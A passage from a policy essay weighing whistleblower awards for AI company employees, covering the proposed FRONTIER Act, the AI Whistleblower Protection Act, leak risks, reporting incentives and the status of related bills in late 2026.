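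**Awards for official safety action.** An agency could pay an award when a report leads the government to act on a danger. The FRONTIER Act already has a suitable trigger for payment. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, unless the Secretary renewed it. The Secretary would have to explain the final order in writing, and the developer could challenge it in court.

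Congress could promise, say, $5 million to anyone whose information contributed significantly to a final order. Officials would already have examined the danger to decide whether to issue the order, so the award would add fairly little work. But such orders would probably be rare, and a sensible developer might fix the problem before the Secretary issued one. The tester should still receive her award if her warning led to that fix.

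The award could therefore include a smaller tier for less drastic action. The bill would let Commerce require an extra assessment when a model's risk changed significantly, and assessors could recommend corrections. An employee might get $500,000 if her information led a developer to adopt one of those corrections. This would reward prevention better but lead to more arguments over whether a correction was important and who deserved credit for it.

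A developer that obeyed an emergency order would owe no penalty, so money for an award would have to come from somewhere else. The bill would charge large developers fees, but only to cover the expenses of a federal registry. Congress could let the fees fund awards too if it wrote this into the statute.

Donors can help whistleblowers without any new law. According to Ganz and Koch, the AI Whistleblower Initiative offers grants for legal defense, a directory of lawyers who often work for free, and a service that lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. A donor could also promise to cover half of the equity a whistleblower lost. In Kokotajlo's case, that would have cost almost $1 million.

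Private support has limits that an official award would not have. Donors might run out of money after a few large cases, and a company could accuse them of buying its secrets for a competitor. A funder that promised money in return for confidential documents might be sued for encouraging a breach of contract. Covering a whistleblower's legal costs and lost income after they have reported to the government is safer than paying for the information.

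| Design | Who decides | Authority needed | Could it cover fact (C)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger penalties | The enforcement agency and the courts | Higher penalties and an award statute | Only if the conduct becomes illegal |
| Fixed awards | An agency with technical experts | An award statute and an appropriation | Yes |
| Awards for official action | The officials who can order the action | Safety powers, an award statute and a source of money | Yes, if officials act |
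| Private support | The donor | None | Yes |

### Who would judge the report

A court can decide whether a company lied to investors, but it has little experience judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts or ready access to them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates models, is one candidate for judging fact (C). If the tester told the center which model version she used and how she got around the safeguards, its staff could try to repeat the test. That would make her report easier to check than many reports of fraud, which depend on what somebody knew or intended. But the center would need access to the model, and developers, who take part in its evaluations voluntarily, might stop cooperating if it also paid their employees to report on them. A separate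 office could decide the awards and ask the center only whether the result was real.

The agency should judge a report by what the employee knew when she made it, and by whether the information was accurate and important. If the agency waited to see whether a disaster happened, a warning that prevented one would look like a false alarm.

Employees should also be able to get advice before they report. Beri and Baker propose a body that would tell a potential whistleblower whether she has reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. They note that this can be hard to judge in AI, for example when a system has not yet been released or used. For fact (C), the advice would have to cover serious dangers as well as violations.

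The reporting channel in the FRONTIER Act would also need changes, because an employee could hardly rely on an award if nobody had to read her report. Members of the public, and so presumably employees, could use the channel to report safety incidents confidentially. Commerce would have to review reports from developers, but it could choose whether to review those from the public.

### Would awards cause leaks?

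An AI developer's secrets can be extremely valuable, and some could help an attacker. An employee hoping for an award might copy far more than she needs to prove her case. The agency's files would also describe many of the industry's most dangerous test results, which would make the files an obvious target for spies.

An award program could limit the first risk by paying only for confidential reports to an approved agency and refusing awards to people who take material they don't need. The tester would need to describe her method and supply the results, but she would have no reason to copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The second risk is harder to remove. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity for the office that receives reports, mainly to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it would also help protect the technical details.

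Awards might also prevent some leaks. An employee who trusts an official channel, and can earn money by using it, has less reason to go to a journalist or an outside organization. Congress would still have to widen the immunity in trade secret law, which now covers only reports of suspected violations. Otherwise, an award for fact (C) would encourage the tester to disclose something her employer might be able to sue her for disclosing.

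### Paying for alarm

Fraud accusations are usually about something that has already happened, whereas safety warnings are often about the future. An employee might sincerely believe a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a colleague with the same evidence says 0.1 percent. If the government pays for warnings, it may hear more from the first employee than from the second. A perjury declaration wouldn't help much because neither is lying.

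Selective reporting could be just as misleading. If testers ran an attack 1,000 times and it worked once, a report that described only the successful attempt would be true but exaggerate the danger. The agency could require whistleblowers to include any contrary results they know of, and it could ask the company for the complete records before deciding anything.

An award program could also pay for facts instead of predictions. The tester's result and a decision to skip a planned test are both facts that other people can check. A memo that predicts catastrophe within two years may be worth reading, but the government shouldn't pay for it unless it contains important information that the company has concealed. This rule would exclude some sincere warnings that turn out to be right. That is probably acceptable, since people can still make such warnings publicly without revealing secrets, as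 the 1,300 employees did.

Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm unless they succeed. That is a good reply when officials are deciding whether to fine a company, but it is less reassuring when they can suspend a model on a preliminary finding, because a mistaken suspension could cost a developer a great deal in 45 days. Agencies should therefore pay awards tied to official action only after the final order, when the developer has had a chance to respond.

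A fixed award also raises a version of the collusion problem. If there is no penalty, an employee could help create a danger and then collect money for reporting it. The program would have to exclude anyone who deliberately caused the danger, while still paying testers whose job is to find out what a model can do.

### Trust inside safety teams

Safety researchers need to discuss half-formed worries and embarrassing results. If a colleague could earn $1 million by reporting one of those discussions, researchers might write less down, and managers might let fewer people see each test. Fewer people would then notice a real danger, so the award program might make the company less safe.

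The False Claims Act research on internal reporting doesn't resolve this objection, because researchers could not observe whether other employees had become less candid. Safety teams may also be more vulnerable to a loss of candor than billing departments, because their work routinely produces preliminary results that look alarming.

The program could reduce the harm by refusing awards for preliminary results that a company was still investigating in good faith. It could also require employees to report internally first and wait, unless the danger was urgent or they had good reason to fear a cover-up. A company that responds well to concerns would then have little reason to fear its own staff. Some loss of trust might remain, which is a reason to test a small program before offering very large awards.

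Even without an award program, a company has a reason to restrict information, because people might lawfully report wrongdoing without being paid. Nobody knows how much more companies would restrict information if awards were available.

### Paying people for doing their job

Developers already pay safety staff to find dangers, so it may seem odd for the government to pay them again for what they find. The SEC largely excludes compliance staff and auditors from awards for a similar reason. An evaluator who expected an award might also report her best findings to the government instead of her employer.

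However, her job is to tell the company about the danger. It doesn't normally include telling the government when the company ignores her, and doing so may end her career. Excluding every safety tester would also exclude the people most likely to know about fact (C).

Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that a researcher who reported a danger to her manager was "merely doing [her] job" and that the law therefore doesn't protect her. They want statutes to explicitly cover this kind of report, known as duty speech. An award statute could fully protect her when she tells her manager, but make her eligible for an award only if she goes to the government after the company has had time to respond.

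The SEC's 120-day wait would often be too long for safety reports, since a developer could release the model in the meantime. A shorter wait would be better, with an exception for urgent danger like the one in the Justice Department's pilot for compliance staff. The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. An award for such a referral would pay them for obeying the law, so the award statute should exclude them.

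### Who has proposed what

Beri and Baker make the clearest case for awards at AI companies. They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Wu (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. *Certified Safe* recommends enhanced whistleblower protections to accompany approval regulation. Ganz and Koch's guide does not recommend awards. It proposes that, as in California, employees receive the civil penalties companies pay for retaliating against them, so an employee who suffered no retaliation would receive nothing.

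Congress has also concentrated on protection, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Protection from retaliation | Award | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No | Pending |
| Grassley-Coons amendment to the defense bill | Yes | No | Offered in June, not yet law |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | No | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No | No | In a House committee, under revision |

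The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. They consider the act the strongest of the current proposals but see three gaps in it. The act's best chance of a vote is probably as part of the annual defense bill. In June Senators Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill, but Congress had not released that bill's final text by early December.

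Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It included whistleblower protections, and its main safety duties would have applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The sponsors then split it into separate bills so that different committees could consider them at once. Eleven of these passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

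The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 without the whistleblower protections. The omission is surprising because Obernolte also cosponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, though he may have expected that bill to provide the protections separately. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined bill in December.

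By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override state AI laws only when they are less strict than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns whistleblowers.

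All of these bills will expire when this Congress ends in January unless they become law. If Trahan reintroduces hers, she could add the missing protections fairly easily, since Congress has two drafts to copy from. Adding an award would take more work, because she would have to give Commerce the power to pay it, decide whether payment would be mandatory, and find money that doesn't depend on a penalty.
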